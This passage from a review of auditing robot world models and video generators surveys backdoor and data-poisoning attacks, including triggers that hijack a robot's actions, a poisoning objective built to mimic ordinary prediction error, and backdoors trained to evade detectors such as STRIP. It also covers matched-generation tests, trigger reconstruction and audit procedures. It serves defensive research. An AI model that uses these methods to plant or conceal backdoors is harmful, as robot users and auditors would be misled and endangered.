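Suppose an unrelated object also vanishes 18.8% of the time. A tester would need about 125 scenes with each object to have an 80% chance of detecting the blue rider's higher rate, or about 360 after correcting for testing 500 candidates. For the yellow rider, 20 scenes would almost always be enough for a single test.

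The harmless objects used for comparison should include some that look nothing like the candidate trigger. The yellow bicycle's rate is only 5.7 points above the blue rider's, so a tester who compared only those two could conclude that neither mattered.

### Following objects and effects through time

For a backdoor like *BadDreamer*, the natural measurement is object persistence, or whether each object in the starting frames is still there in the generated ones. Shuai and colleagues counted the rider as erased only if missing from all four predicted frames. This prevents a detector's mistake in one frame from counting as an erasure, but it excludes a rider who vanishes and then returns. An auditor could record both complete erasures and temporary disappearances.

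The candidate should be visible in every starting frame, because *BadDreamer* worked less well when the rider appeared in only some of them. A generator that starts from a single photograph avoids this problem.

*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) poisons world models that simulated robots use to choose their actions. The trigger is a magenta sphere that can't collide with anything and doesn't affect the physics or the reward, so in a matched pair the robot should behave the same way with and without it. When the sphere is in view, the poisoned system takes the attacker's chosen action, and it can continue to do so after the sphere disappears. Without the trigger, the poisoned system kept at least 98.8% of its normal performance.

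The tester should therefore let both clips run on after the candidate object leaves the picture. Laboratories may cut long clips into shorter pieces for training data, so a piece could contain an error but not the object that caused it. A search for clips with that object would then miss that piece.

Other backdoors stop working when the trigger disappears. In one test in *When the World Lies*, the similarity between the robot's action and the attacker's target (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.02 before the trigger appeared, 0.88 while it was visible and 0.06 afterwards. Both papers study agents that plan with compressed states, so the tester would compare the agents' actions instead of generated videos.

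### Comparing two generators

A difference between matched generations shows that the error depends on the sticker, but the sticker may not be a planted trigger. It may cause the error by hiding the edge of the shelf, for example. Running the same experiment on a second generator from another source can help distinguish the two explanations, because a hidden edge would probably cause errors in both generators.

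Different generators produce different clips anyway, so the tester should compare the sticker's effect in each generator instead of comparing their clips directly. In the invented example, suppose the second generator misplaces the cup in 14% of clips with the sticker and 11% with the harmless object. The sticker's effect is then 3 points, compared with 20 in the first generator. With 200 scenes for each generator and 10 scenes where the second one fails with both objects, the 95% interval for this 17-point gap is about 8 to 26 points. The first generator evidently has a problem that the second doesn't share, though the cause could still be an accidental flaw in its training data.

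*When the World Lies* provides some support for this approach, although its comparison models were clean versions of the same kind of model. Adding the trigger left a clean model's score at 940 on a walking task and lowered it from 887 to 875 on a running task. With poisoned models, the score fell from 961 to 42 on walking and from 861 to 1 on running. Without the trigger, the poisoned model's predictions drifted only slightly more than a clean model's, and the difference could be distinguished from normal variation only with a paired clean reference. Laboratories rarely have such a reference, and nobody seems to have tested an independent generator as a substitute on video.

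The generators also need to have independent starting weights and training data. Two models adapted from the same downloaded weights could share a backdoor, and so could two unrelated models trained on the same purchased recordings. Agreement between such models is therefore weak evidence that neither has a backdoor.

### Detectors that perturb the input

Several published detectors also change the input and compare the results, but they do so to test whether a given input contains a trigger. An auditor of a generator usually has no triggered input to start with.

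*UFID* (2024) makes small random changes to an input and generates an output from each version. A clean input should give varied outputs, while a triggered one should keep producing the attacker's target. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested UFID and their own detector, SET, on five attacks against a text-to-image model. SET changes the strength of the connections between the prompt and the image inside the model, then measures how the model's internal responses change. The scores below give the probability, in percent, that a detector rates a triggered prompt as more suspicious than a clean one, with 50 being the score for guessing.

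| Attack | UFID | SET |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| EvilEdit | 49.0 | 83.4 |
| Rickrolling | 37.4 | 99.6 |
| BadT2I | 28.7 | 99.9 |
| IBA | 13.7 | 92.9 |
| Average | 45.7 | 95.1 |

UFID succeeds only against VillanDiffusion, probably because that attack can make the generator produce one fixed image. EvilEdit instead replaces one object, so the rest of the image can still vary. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that checking the diversity of outputs fails on newer attacks. Errors in robot clips are more like the changes EvilEdit makes. A generator could put the cup 10 cm too far to the left in many different kitchens, so a tester should measure the cup's position rather than the overall similarity of the clips.

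UFID's exact scores are uncertain, since Li, Liu and colleagues measured 71.4 for it on BadT2I with a slightly different model and other prompts. SET's average also doesn't show its practical weakness on IBA, which uses natural sentence structure as its trigger. SET ranks IBA prompts well but classifies only 64.9% of them correctly, because a cut-off learned from clean prompts doesn't separate clean prompts from triggered ones well.

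Perturbation can also disable a trigger. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) makes small changes to the prompt that preserve its meaning. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the prompt in very different words that should still produce a similar picture. This method needs no access to the weights and works particularly well on backdoors in the text encoder. But rewriting the prompt wouldn't remove a visual trigger, such as a yellow sticker in a photograph.

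Li, Liu and colleagues come closest to matched generation when they search a suspicious prompt for the trigger. They replace each word in turn with several harmless ones and calculate

Cᵢ = S(prompt) − median of S(prompt with word i replaced)

where S is the detector's anomaly score. A large drop suggests that word i belongs to the trigger. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, this identified every trigger word in 98.8% of prompts with a one-word trigger and 89.2% of prompts where the trigger was a whole sentence. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, it succeeded in 87.5% of prompts in a test with a special character as the trigger. The score requires access to the model's internals. An auditor could try the same approach on a suspicious robot clip by removing or replacing the objects in its first frame one at a time, but this remains untested.

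The results on video are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues changed the prompts given to their poisoned text-to-video models by inserting characters, covering parts of the text and swapping sections. Small changes left the backdoor working, and large ones destroyed much of the content the user had asked for. Wu and colleagues tried two detectors on *BadAction*, and UFID was the weaker. It found 18% of the camera-movement triggers, 34% to 54% of triggers in the starting image, and 10% to 15% of triggers that combined two or three inputs.

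An attacker can also train a backdoor to evade a detector. *When the World Lies* tests a method called STRIP, which blends the camera image with eight clean images and checks whether the robot still chooses the same action. On the same 0-to-100 scale, it scored 100 for a red patch but 72 for a faint pattern. Checking the model's internal description of the image, rather than the action, raised the score for the faint pattern to 100. The researchers then trained a new backdoor to treat blended images as clean. The score fell to 49, while the trigger still took control in 96% of episodes.

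The same training could probably remove the near misses that remained in *BadDreamer*, so that only the exact yellow rider had any effect. It wouldn't hide the difference between clips with and without the true trigger, because the attack does harm only through that difference. An attacker could still make the error occur in only a few percent of triggered clips, and the tester would then need thousands of pairs for each candidate trigger.

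## Inspecting the dataset and the model weights for poisoning

A matched test can confirm that a yellow sticker is a trigger, but only if someone thinks to try a sticker. An auditor without a candidate trigger can look for training examples that stand apart from the rest, or use the model's weights to search for an input that makes it behave strangely. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers and generators, and the methods rely on properties that robot video may not have.

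### Separating poisoned examples by their features

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called internal features, before it produces an output. Suppose an attacker adds yellow stickers to pictures of stop signs and labels the pictures "speed limit". To fit those labels, the network has to use the sticker. The poisoned pictures therefore tend to have different features from the pictures of real speed limit signs in the same class.

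Activation clustering, a method from 2018, takes all the examples with one label, reduces their features to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups. If the groups are clearly separate and one is much smaller, the auditor inspects the smaller one.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) looks for a direction instead of a group. The auditor finds the direction v in which the features vary most and scores each example by how far it lies from the average along v:

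sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

Here hᵢ is the feature vector of example i and h̄ is the average feature vector for its label. The auditor removes the highest-scoring examples, usually 1.5 times the number thought to be poisoned, and retrains on the rest.

This method works only if the poisoning causes more variation than anything else in the data. If a share p of the examples is shifted by a distance d, the variance in that direction rises by p(1 − p)d². Suppose the features of ordinary robot clips have a variance of 9 in the direction that reflects the lighting and 1 in most others. If the sticker shifts the features by 10 in one of those other directions and appears in 10% of the clips, the variance there rises to 10, and the method finds the sticker clips. If it appears in 1% of the clips, the variance rises only to about 2, and the method removes clips with unusual lighting instead. The sticker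 clips are still ten standard deviations from the average, but in a direction that the auditor has no reason to examine.

Rescaling the features so that clean data varies equally in every direction would help, but the auditor needs a good estimate of that variation. Clustering has a similar weakness because it always produces two groups, and in a set of robot clips these could easily be two kitchens, or the real clips and the generated ones.

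### When the labels look correct

Both methods work best when the poisoned examples have the wrong label, because a stop sign looks out of place among speed limit signs. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) describes an attack that kept the labels correct. It added a specially computed pattern to some videos of the class the attacker wanted the model to output, so a person checking the training set would find, say, a video of clapping labelled "clapping". The trained model still put other videos into that class when they contained the pattern, and the attack resisted existing detection methods.

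Poisoned robot clips are closer to this case than to the mislabelled stop sign. A clip in which the arm sets the cup down 10 cm too far to the left shows a real attempt at the task, and its action labels match the motion. Robot actions have no classes. An auditor can group clips by instruction, but the sticker clips belong in the same group as the clean ones. In some clean clips the shelf is 10 cm farther to the left, so a policy's features for those clips may closely resemble those for the poisoned ones.

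Detection also depends on which network's features the auditor inspects. A policy that has learned the backdoor must represent the sticker somewhere in its features, but a general video model may not represent such a small object. The auditor may therefore have to train a policy on the suspect data and inspect that policy's features.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of either method on generated robot demonstrations. Holk and colleagues' neighbour comparisons also use internal features and worked well on real robot recordings, but they are meant to detect accidental mismatches between the motion and the instruction. A demonstration in which the arm follows the instruction but misses by 10 cm wouldn't contain such a mismatch.

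### Small changes to the data that updates a world model

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, tested a subtler kind of poisoning on simulated robots. In their setup, a developer periodically updates a working world model with new recordings. An attacker can alter up to 10% of the new transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The attacker changes only the next state, so the recorded effect of the action is slightly wrong.

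The attack has two stages. The attacker first searches for a harmful world model, one that leads the robot to plan badly although its predictions stay close to reality. This search requires the victim's weights. The attacker then picks the transitions that disagree most with the harmful model and adjusts their next states to minimise

(1 − α)(1 − cos(G_real, G_target)) + α Σ (‖s̃′ − s′‖ − ‖P(s, a) − s′‖)²

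G_real is the direction in which the poisoned data would push the weights during training, and G_target is the direction that leads to the harmful model. The first term aligns these two directions. In the second term, s′ is the true next state, s̃′ is the altered one, and P(s, a) is the current model's prediction. This term makes each alteration about as large as the model's ordinary prediction error, and the coefficient α sets how much priority the attacker gives to hiding the alterations. The two stages together took one to two hours on a single desktop graphics card.

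With α at 0.9 or higher, the attack lowered the robot's score on all 12 tasks in the main experiment by 4% to 25%, with a median loss of about 11%. On two of the tasks, a version that targeted a randomly distorted model did slightly more harm. These losses are modest, but the attacker can do much more damage by accepting a larger change in the updated model. In one such test on a walking humanoid, altering 500 of 5,000 transitions cut the score from 866 to 521, while altering 50 cut it only to 844. When the developer mixed the 500 altered transitions into a set of 25,000, the score was 679.

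The attack has no trigger, so the robot plans worse even in ordinary use. A developer could notice a large drop in performance by testing the robot before and after each update, but could not detect a backdoor this way. A 4% drop would be easy to attribute to chance.

### How detection and robust training fared

Hu and colleagues tried to detect the altered data with a clean reference model. The detector measures how far each recorded next state is from the model's prediction and adds up the excess error over a recording, so many small discrepancies can together trigger an alarm. As before, the maximum ranking score in the table is 100, and 50 is no better than guessing.

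| Task | α | Ranking score | Poisoned recordings flagged | Clean recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 0.1 | 86.4 | 40% | 6% |
| Pushing an object | 0.9 | 50.9 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.1 | 66.5 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid walking | 0.9 | 52.0 | 10% | 10% |

The detector helps somewhat against a careless attacker but hardly at all against a careful one. The formula suggests as much, because the careful attacker has trained the alterations to look like ordinary prediction errors. The walking results come from only ten recordings of each kind.

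In a check that comes close to a spectral test, the team plotted the 500 altered states from the walking task with the originals along the two directions of greatest variation. The two sets largely overlapped and had nearly the same average. The team presents the plot only as a rough check. The model describes each state with 512 numbers, so the poisoning could still show up in another direction. But spectral signatures depend on poisoned examples shifting together, and here the attacker adjusts each state separately.

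TRIM, a robust training method, discards the transitions with the largest prediction errors, 20% of them in this test, and trains on the rest. The humanoid scored 521 without TRIM and 183 with it. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM discarded clean transitions and kept the poisoned ones. If all 1,000 discarded transitions were clean, the poisoned share would rise from 10% to 12.5%, which seems too small a change to explain the whole drop. The discarded transitions may also have been valuable, because a model learns most from the cases it predicts badly. Scores varied widely between episodes, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but there is no sign that TRIM helped.

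A simple consistency check can catch the basic attack when the developer stores whole recordings. Each step's next state should match the starting state of the following step, but the attacker changes only one of the two copies. The team therefore built a version that changes both. Altering 5% of transitions this way lowered the walking score to 784, compared with 868 for the clean model in the main experiment.

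Most of these experiments altered compressed internal states directly. In a preliminary test, the team used a model trained on one task to alter raw observations, then gave the data to a different model trained on many tasks. The average score fell by about 18% on a pushing task and 19% on a soccer task, but results varied very widely. The team didn't test a video generator.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

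A laboratory that downloads a generator can inspect its weights but not its training data. Trigger reconstruction uses optimisation to search for an unknown trigger.

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) did this for diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In the attacks studied, the trigger is a pattern added to the starting noise, such as a white square. The model generates ordinary images unless the trigger is present, in which case it always generates one image chosen by the attacker, such as a pink hat.

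The model has to carry the trigger's influence from one denoising step to the next, so adding the trigger shifts the model's average output by a multiple of the trigger itself. The search looks for a pattern τ with this property by minimising

‖E[M(ε + τ)] − λτ‖

where M is the model's output at the noisiest step, ε is random noise, E is the average over many samples of it, and λ is a constant. The search needs no training data and no knowledge of the attack.

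The auditor then adds the recovered pattern to fresh noise, generates a batch of images and measures how much they differ from one another. Nearly identical images suggest a backdoor. On 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, detection accuracy was between 98% and 100% for every attack tested. The team also used the recovered pattern to repair the models, which cut the attack's success rate by 99% on average with little loss of image quality. The backdoor remained almost fully effective when they tested ordinary fine-tuning on clean images.

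These are excellent results for a narrow kind of attack. The method assumes that the trigger is in the noise and that it always produces nearly the same picture. A trigger such as a yellow sticker would instead be in the photograph that starts the clip, and the faulty clips could show many different kitchens, each with the cup in the wrong place.

Backdoors in image generators are also more varied than the ones Elijah was built for. Lin and colleagues distinguish three types of attack and five types of target in their benchmark, BackdoorDM. The EvilEdit attack, for example, replaces one object and lets the rest of the image vary, so a test for nearly identical images would probably miss it, as UFID did.

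Nobody appears to have shown trigger reconstruction working on a video generator. The attacks on video models described earlier, such as *BadVideo*, put their triggers in prompts, frames or camera movements, not in the noise. Video generators are also large, and the search has to run them many times. A more basic problem is deciding what to search for. A fixed pattern in the noise should have no consistent meaning, so a strong response to one is suspicious. But changes to the first frame are supposed to change the video, so a search for image changes with large effects would probably find ordinary ones, such as a hand in front of the gripper, long before it found a trigger such as a sticker.

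### A backdoor that survives clean training

*When the World Lies*, from September 2026, is the most thorough test so far of what a user can learn from a downloaded world model. In its setup, the attacker controls only the released weights. The user supplies the data, goal and evaluation, all clean, and never encounters the trigger. The tested models predict compressed states instead of video frames, so the paper doesn't show how a backdoored video generator would behave.

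One group of experiments uses DreamerV3, in which a policy learns by practising inside the world model's predictions. The attacker doesn't know what policy the user will train, so the backdoor has to make that policy learn the attacker's action during its own training. To do this, the attacker adds four terms to the world model's training objective. In the table, e turns an image o into an internal state, T adds the trigger, f predicts the next state, and a* is the attacker's action.

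| Term to minimise | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| ‖e(T(o)) − z*‖² | Any image with the trigger becomes the same state, z* |
| Σₖ ‖fᵏ(z*, a*) − z*‖² | Repeating the attacker's action keeps the robot steadily at z* |
| ‖f(z*, a) − z_trap‖², for other actions a | Any other action leads to a bad state |
| ‖f(z_trap, a) − z_trap‖² | No action leads out of the bad state |

The attacker chooses z* as an average of ordinary states, so the user's policy will meet similar states during clean training. In those states only one action avoids disaster, so the policy learns to take it. When the trigger later appears in front of the camera, the model converts the image to z* and the policy takes that action. Without the first term, the attack stopped working entirely because nothing connected the trigger to z*.

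On the walking task, the policy took the attacker's action at every step where the trigger was present. The backdoor also survived when the attacker prepared a model for walking and the user trained the policy to run. With the trigger present, the running score fell from 445 to 40, although only four of the six joints moved as the attacker intended.

The other experiments use LeWorldModel, which has no policy. At each step, a planner tries many action sequences in the model and picks the one that seems to end closest to the goal. The attacker runs an imitation of the planner's search during training and adjusts the model until the search selects the attacker's action. The table gives success rates, including those of clean models, which show how much harm the trigger does just by being in the picture.

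| Task | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (moving an arm to a target) | 81% | 52% | 78% | 11% |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 87% | 87% | 87% | 29% |
| PushT (pushing an object) | 96% | 94% | 82% | 1% |
| Cube (moving a block) | 68% | 60% | 67% | 25% |

Changing the planner's settings didn't protect the user. On Reacher, the planner chose an action close to the attacker's in at least 81% of triggered steps under every setting tested.

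### Ordinary checks on the downloaded model

A careful user would check how well the model reconstructs images and predicts the next step. The researchers trained four poisoned and seven clean versions of DreamerV3 and compared them on measures like these. Three poisoned versions fell within the range of the clean ones on every measure, while the fourth was clearly abnormal.

The three-out-of-four result comes from a small sample, and its 95% interval runs from about 30% to 95%. But an attacker can train several versions, run the same checks and release one that passes, so even a low pass rate would be enough for the attacker. The user is also unlikely to have seven clean models for comparison. Even seven would be too few to be reliable, because a new clean model has a one in four chance of falling outside the range of the other seven on any single measure.

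The poisoning sometimes leaves other signs. On a four-legged walking task, the user's policy scored 519 without the trigger, while a policy trained on a clean model scored 697. A user with only the poisoned model might conclude that the task was hard.

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the trigger by adapting a method called DECREE, which searches for a small image change that makes many different images produce nearly the same internal state. When they gave the search the attacker's state z*, it separated poisoned models from clean ones. The recovered change brought images close to z* in the poisoned models (similarities of 0.51 to 0.89) but not in the clean ones (0.03 to 0.20). A real auditor wouldn't know z*. Without it, scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.95 for poisoned models and from 0.28 to 0.95 for clean ones, so no cut-off could separate them reliably.

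### Trying to repair the model

A user who can't tell whether a model is poisoned might retrain it on clean data as a precaution. *When the World Lies* reports several such repairs on Reacher. A step counts as hijacked when the planner's action points close to the direction the attacker wants.

| Repair | Hijacked steps | Success with trigger | Success without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 11% | 78% |
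| Fine-tuning on clean data | 39% | 8% | 81% |
| Removing the 10% least active units, then fine-tuning | 39% | 7% | 82% |
| Removing the 20% of units most sensitive to disturbance | 62% | 5% | 77% |
| Removing 80% of units by the same rule | 23% | 16% | 32% |
| Retraining to match a fine-tuned copy | 27% | 5% | 67% |

Fine-tuning removed much of the attacker's control over the direction of movement, but the robot still failed almost every time the trigger was present. Some of that failure comes from the trigger itself, which lowered even a clean model's success on the Reacher task from 81% to 52%. Perhaps 29 of the 73 points the fine-tuned model lost would therefore have been lost without the backdoor, but the remaining 44 are still a large effect. An auditor who measured only hijacked steps would greatly overestimate how much fine-tuning had repaired the model.

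On the walking task, ordinary fine-tuning left all the triggered steps hijacked. The team then raised the learning rate to make larger updates, and did the same with clean models. Each pair of numbers is the score without the trigger, then with it.

| Learning rate | Poisoned model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
| 0.001 | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
| 0.003 | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |

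The highest rate did remove the backdoor, but it also reduced the poisoned model's performance by about a third. It ruined the clean model, so it would be a poor precaution for someone who doesn't know whether their model is poisoned. With less clean data, the same rate ruined both models.

How far this applies to generated demonstrations depends on how a laboratory uses its generator. A policy that practises inside an action-conditioned model could fall into the same kind of trap. In the DreamGen pattern, the policy copies finished clips, so a backdoor can reach it only through errors in the clips or their labels, which the laboratory can at least look for.

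### Detecting the trigger while the robot works

An attacker can train a backdoor to evade STRIP, the blending detector described earlier. The version of STRIP that compares actions is also slow, because it has to plan once for the camera image and once for each of its eight blends. *When the World Lies* describes this as impractical for real-time control. Comparing internal states takes much less computation because it doesn't require running the planner.

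Even a perfect detector would only flag the current image as suspicious. It would not identify the right action, and the robot must act at every step. The robot could also compare each predicted state with the next camera image, but it would detect a mismatch only after taking the first bad action. A policy being trained inside the model cannot use this check because it has no real next image.

A laboratory that generates training clips has an easier task because it can replace a suspicious starting photograph and doesn't have to decide within a fraction of a second. Computing time could still be a problem. Generating eight extra clips from blended images for each of the 240,000 clips in Jang and colleagues' kitchen experiment would raise the generation time from 54 hours to about 20 days on the same 1,500 processors. A check that uses only the generator's internal representation of the photograph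 would need far less computation, but nobody seems to have tried one on a video generator.

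## Combining the tests into one audit

These tests find different faults and take very different amounts of work. Checking joint limits takes little computation, while a matched experiment on 500 candidate triggers takes about 100,000 new clips. A laboratory should therefore run the least demanding tests first and use the more demanding ones on the demonstrations that remain.

### An order of work

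1. Record the source of every clip, including the generator, the prompt and the models that labelled it.
2. Set aside a random sample of about 400 clips before any filtering. People watch each clip next to a replay of its actions and note the faults.
3. Run the physical checks on the whole batch.
4. Replay the action labels, or infer the actions again with a second model, and compare the results with the clip.
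5. Check the instruction, outcome and safety labels against what the clip shows.
6. Generate matched clips with and without the candidate triggers.
7. Have people check a random sample of the clips that passed, and a second sample weighted towards risky scenes.
8. Train a trial policy on the accepted clips and test it with and without the candidate triggers.

The laboratory should run every automatic test on all 400 clips from step 2, including those an earlier test rejected. Otherwise it can't measure how many bad clips each test catches, how many good ones it rejects, or whether two tests miss the same clips. Step 6 tests the generator rather than the batch, so the laboratory can do it before generating the batch. It should repeat step 6 whenever the generator changes.

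*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), recommends fixing the acceptance thresholds before anyone looks at the final results. This is sensible because a laboratory that has already paid for a batch will be tempted to loosen a threshold that the batch narrowly fails.

Some laboratories already do something like steps 3 to 5. The RLDX-1 pipeline filters first on video quality and then on whether the actions match the motion, as *RoboCurate* does. *Ego2Robot* (2026) turns videos of people into robot training data and applies three levels of filtering, one of which uses a vision-language model to compare the robot's actions with the person's original intention. The resulting dataset has 18,561 hours of data for 15 types of robot. One person watching eight hours every working day would need about nine years to watch it all, so reviewers have to sample.

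Simply pooling the risk-weighted sample from step 7 with the random sample gives a misleading error rate. Suppose 8,592 clips pass the filters, and 192 of them show a person's hand. Reviewers watch all 192 and find 12 faulty clips, then watch a random 300 of the other 8,400 and find 6. Each clip in the random sample represents 28 clips, so the estimate for the batch is 12 + 6 × 28 = 180 faulty clips, or 2.1%. Pooling the samples would give 18 out of 492, or 3.7%.

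### What to record

Liu and colleagues recommend attaching provenance metadata to demonstrations, captions, maps, simulator assets and generated clips. For a generated demonstration, a useful record would cover:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Starting frame | Original file, supplier, camera, any edits |
| Generator | Exact weights, and the recordings used to adapt it |
| Generation | Prompt, seed and settings |
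| Action labels | Labeller, and the recordings it trained on |
| Other labels | Judge, version and the question it answered |
| Tests | Each score, cut-off and decision |

A policy can train without this record, but an auditor needs an old clip's seed and prompt to run a matched test on it. If a supplier turns out to have sold altered recordings, the laboratory can also use the record to find every clip that started from one of them. If the generator was also trained on those recordings, the laboratory can't use the record to tell which clips they influenced, so everything that generator produced is suspect.

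A record of where data came from can be accurate even when the data is poisoned. In the attack by Rathbun and colleagues, the record would correctly name the company that supplied the altered frames. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, would show only that nobody had changed the frames since the company sent them.

Changing one component can invalidate earlier test results. Wang and colleagues recommend treating a robot system as a versioned combination of models, data, thresholds and controllers, and fixing the versions before testing. If a laboratory replaces its labeller, for example, it needs to repeat the action tests even if the videos are the same.

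The survey cites the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as guidance for documenting intended use, measurements and controls after deployment. It adds that such guidance doesn't replace validating the particular system. Liu and colleagues likewise consider existing safety and cybersecurity standards a useful baseline, but they want developers of these robots to also log predicted futures, blocked actions, model updates and incidents.

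The audit should also document the simulator, because a replay test is only as credible as the simulator that runs it. Wang and colleagues ask testers to name the "evaluation oracle", which is whatever decides whether a prediction or action was correct, and to state which parts of reality it leaves out. For a replay test, the record would include the simulator's version, its friction and mass values, and how often commands from the real robot produced the same outcome in simulation.

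### A batch of 10,000 clips

In *RoboCurate*'s hand-labelled sample, 6.75% of the clips had an accurate video but wrong actions. At that rate, a batch of 10,000 contains 675 such clips. A replay filter that catches 70.4% of them removes 475 and leaves 200.

The team doesn't report how many good clips the filter rejected in the same sample, so the false-alarm rates below are assumptions.

| Good clips wrongly rejected (assumed) | Good clips lost | Good clips kept | Wrong clips left | Wrong share of accepted clips |
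|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 466 | 8,859 | 200 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 933 | 8,392 | 200 | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2,331 | 6,994 | 200 | 2.8% |
| 40% | 3,730 | 5,595 | 200 | 3.5% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 10%, about two thirds of the rejected clips are good. Higher rates are quite plausible. On the video pairs the team constructed to test its probe, catching 70% of the mismatches would have meant wrongly rejecting between a quarter and a half of the matching pairs. Errors in generated clips may be easier to detect, however.

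The starting figure is also uncertain. With 27 faulty clips in a sample of 400, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 4.7% to 9.6%, so the batch could contain about 470 to 960 wrong clips. These figures exclude clips with impossible physics or a wrong safety label.

The replay filter also does not catch poisoned clips whose actions match their video. Suppose 100 of the clips show the arm putting the cup in the wrong place beside a yellow sticker, with accurate action labels. The filter removes 10% of them, the same false-alarm rate as for good clips, and keeps 90. Because it removes a larger share of the rest of the batch, the poisoned share rises slightly, from 1.00% to 1.05%.

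### Why catch rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose the laboratory adds a second test that catches 60% of the wrong clips. It is tempting to say that the first test misses 29.6%, the second misses 40% of those, and so only 11.8% of the wrong clips, or 80, remain. This is correct only if the second test is as good on the clips that the first one missed as it is on the others. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

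If both tests use the same tracker, and it loses the gripper in a fifth of the wrong clips, neither test can catch those 135 clips. To reach their overall rates, the tests must catch 88% and 75% of the remaining 540. If their errors on those are independent, both tests miss 3% of them, or about 16 clips. That leaves 151 wrong clips in total, nearly twice the 80 expected from multiplying the tests' overall miss rates. In the worst case, the second test catches only clips that the first has already caught, and all 200 that the first missed remain.

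Tests that rely on the same model as a judge can make the same mistakes. In the main experiments in *RoboCurate*, Gemini 3 Pro writes the instructions for new clips, checks whether each clip followed its instruction, and writes a new instruction if it didn't. A related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rates the arm's motion. If Gemini 3 Pro mistakes a jar for a cup, it could write the wrong instruction and then approve the clip. The replay filter uses a different video model, so it is less likely to repeat Gemini's mistakes, but it doesn't check what the object is.

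The laboratory should run both tests on the same hand-checked sample to estimate how many wrong clips they both miss. A sample of 400 may contain too few wrong clips for this, since the replay filter missed only eight of the 27. The tester can add more wrong clips by deliberately mismatching good clips and action labels, much as *RoboCurate* did to train its probe, but the result then applies only to the kinds of error the tester added.

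False alarms add up across tests, as they do across physical rules. Two tests that each reject 10% of good clips would together reject about 1,770 good clips from this batch if their false alarms were independent.

### What filters remove besides errors

A near miss often involves a sudden stop or a hand that partly blocks the camera. Both make tracking harder, so physical checks may reject many valid near-miss clips. If a batch has 100 good clips in which the arm stops abruptly to avoid someone's hand, and the filters reject 60% of them but only 10% of other good clips, the average false-alarm rate will still look fine even though the robot has lost most of its examples of stopping for a person.

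*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) suggests what can happen when training data lacks dangerous outcomes. The researchers had world models predict what came next in 100 scenes from videos of real car accidents, starting half a second before the collision. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted a collision in 9% and 12% of scenes. A model trained on both accident videos and ordinary driving predicted a collision in 86%, but it also predicted collisions in 8% of similar clips that contained none, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM.

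Missing accidents may not explain the whole difference. The new model's training also put extra weight on nearby road users, and its accident videos came from the same collection as the test scenes. The bias in the older models came from how people collect driving data, but a filter that deletes unusual events could create a similar bias.

A policy shouldn't imitate collisions, so a laboratory should leave clips of accidents out of the policy's training data. It can store the valid ones separately, with correct labels, and use them to train the generator or a safety judge. Clips in which the robot avoids an accident should stay in the policy's training data.

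Filtering can also favour easy movements. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good clips and 10% of bad ones, and that half of the generator's clips of wiping a table are good but only 5% of its clips of opening a jar are.

| Per 1,000 clips generated | Good clips accepted | Bad clips accepted | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a table | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| Opening a jar | 45 | 95 | 68% |

If the laboratory generates equal numbers of wiping and jar-opening clips, the accepted data will mostly show wiping. If it keeps generating until it has equal numbers of accepted clips, most of the jar clips among them will be bad. It should therefore report acceptance and error rates for each task, and may have to collect real recordings of opening jars.

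The risk grows when developers train the generator on a judge's scores, because the generator learns to produce whatever scores well. *DreamTrue* (2026) uses feedback from a learned video judge to make a robot world model's interactions more plausible. According to the paper, when something blocks the view, the system may generate or reward interactions that look right but are physically wrong. An auditor should use a different judge from the one that trained the generator or selected its output.

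### Training a trial policy

Tests on clips can't show how much a policy will learn from the faults that remain. Training a policy on the accepted clips is a more direct test, and it takes modest compute. In *RoboCurate*, pretraining on real recordings and 10,000 generated clips took about 126 GPU-hours, or a little over a day on four GPUs. Adapting an existing policy to a few tasks took about 4 GPU-hours.

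The laboratory should train a second policy in the same way but without the generated clips. It should then test both policies with the yellow sticker suspected of being a trigger, with a harmless object in its place, and with neither. If the sticker makes the first policy fail much more often but hardly affects the second, the generated clips are probably responsible. Training each policy more than once helps rule out chance differences between training runs.

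The number of trials needed depends on how reliably the backdoor works. Huang and colleagues note that earlier attacks of this kind often fail to make the robot complete the attacker's task when only a few demonstrations are poisoned. If the right trigger works in, say, 14% of trials, 20 trials have a 95% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. Testing 500 candidate triggers this way takes 10,000 trials. That is feasible in a simulator but not on most real robots, where the laboratory would have to test only the most suspicious candidates.

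Testing the policy inside a world model would be cheaper, but it could hide the problem. *ProWorld* (2026) describes how a world model may show a missed grasp as a successful lift. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. The team found pairs of similar scenes in which a change in an object's position, angle or size lowered a policy's success rate in an ordinary simulator. They then ran the same policies in seven world models. In the two-armed RoboTwin tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the change in success.

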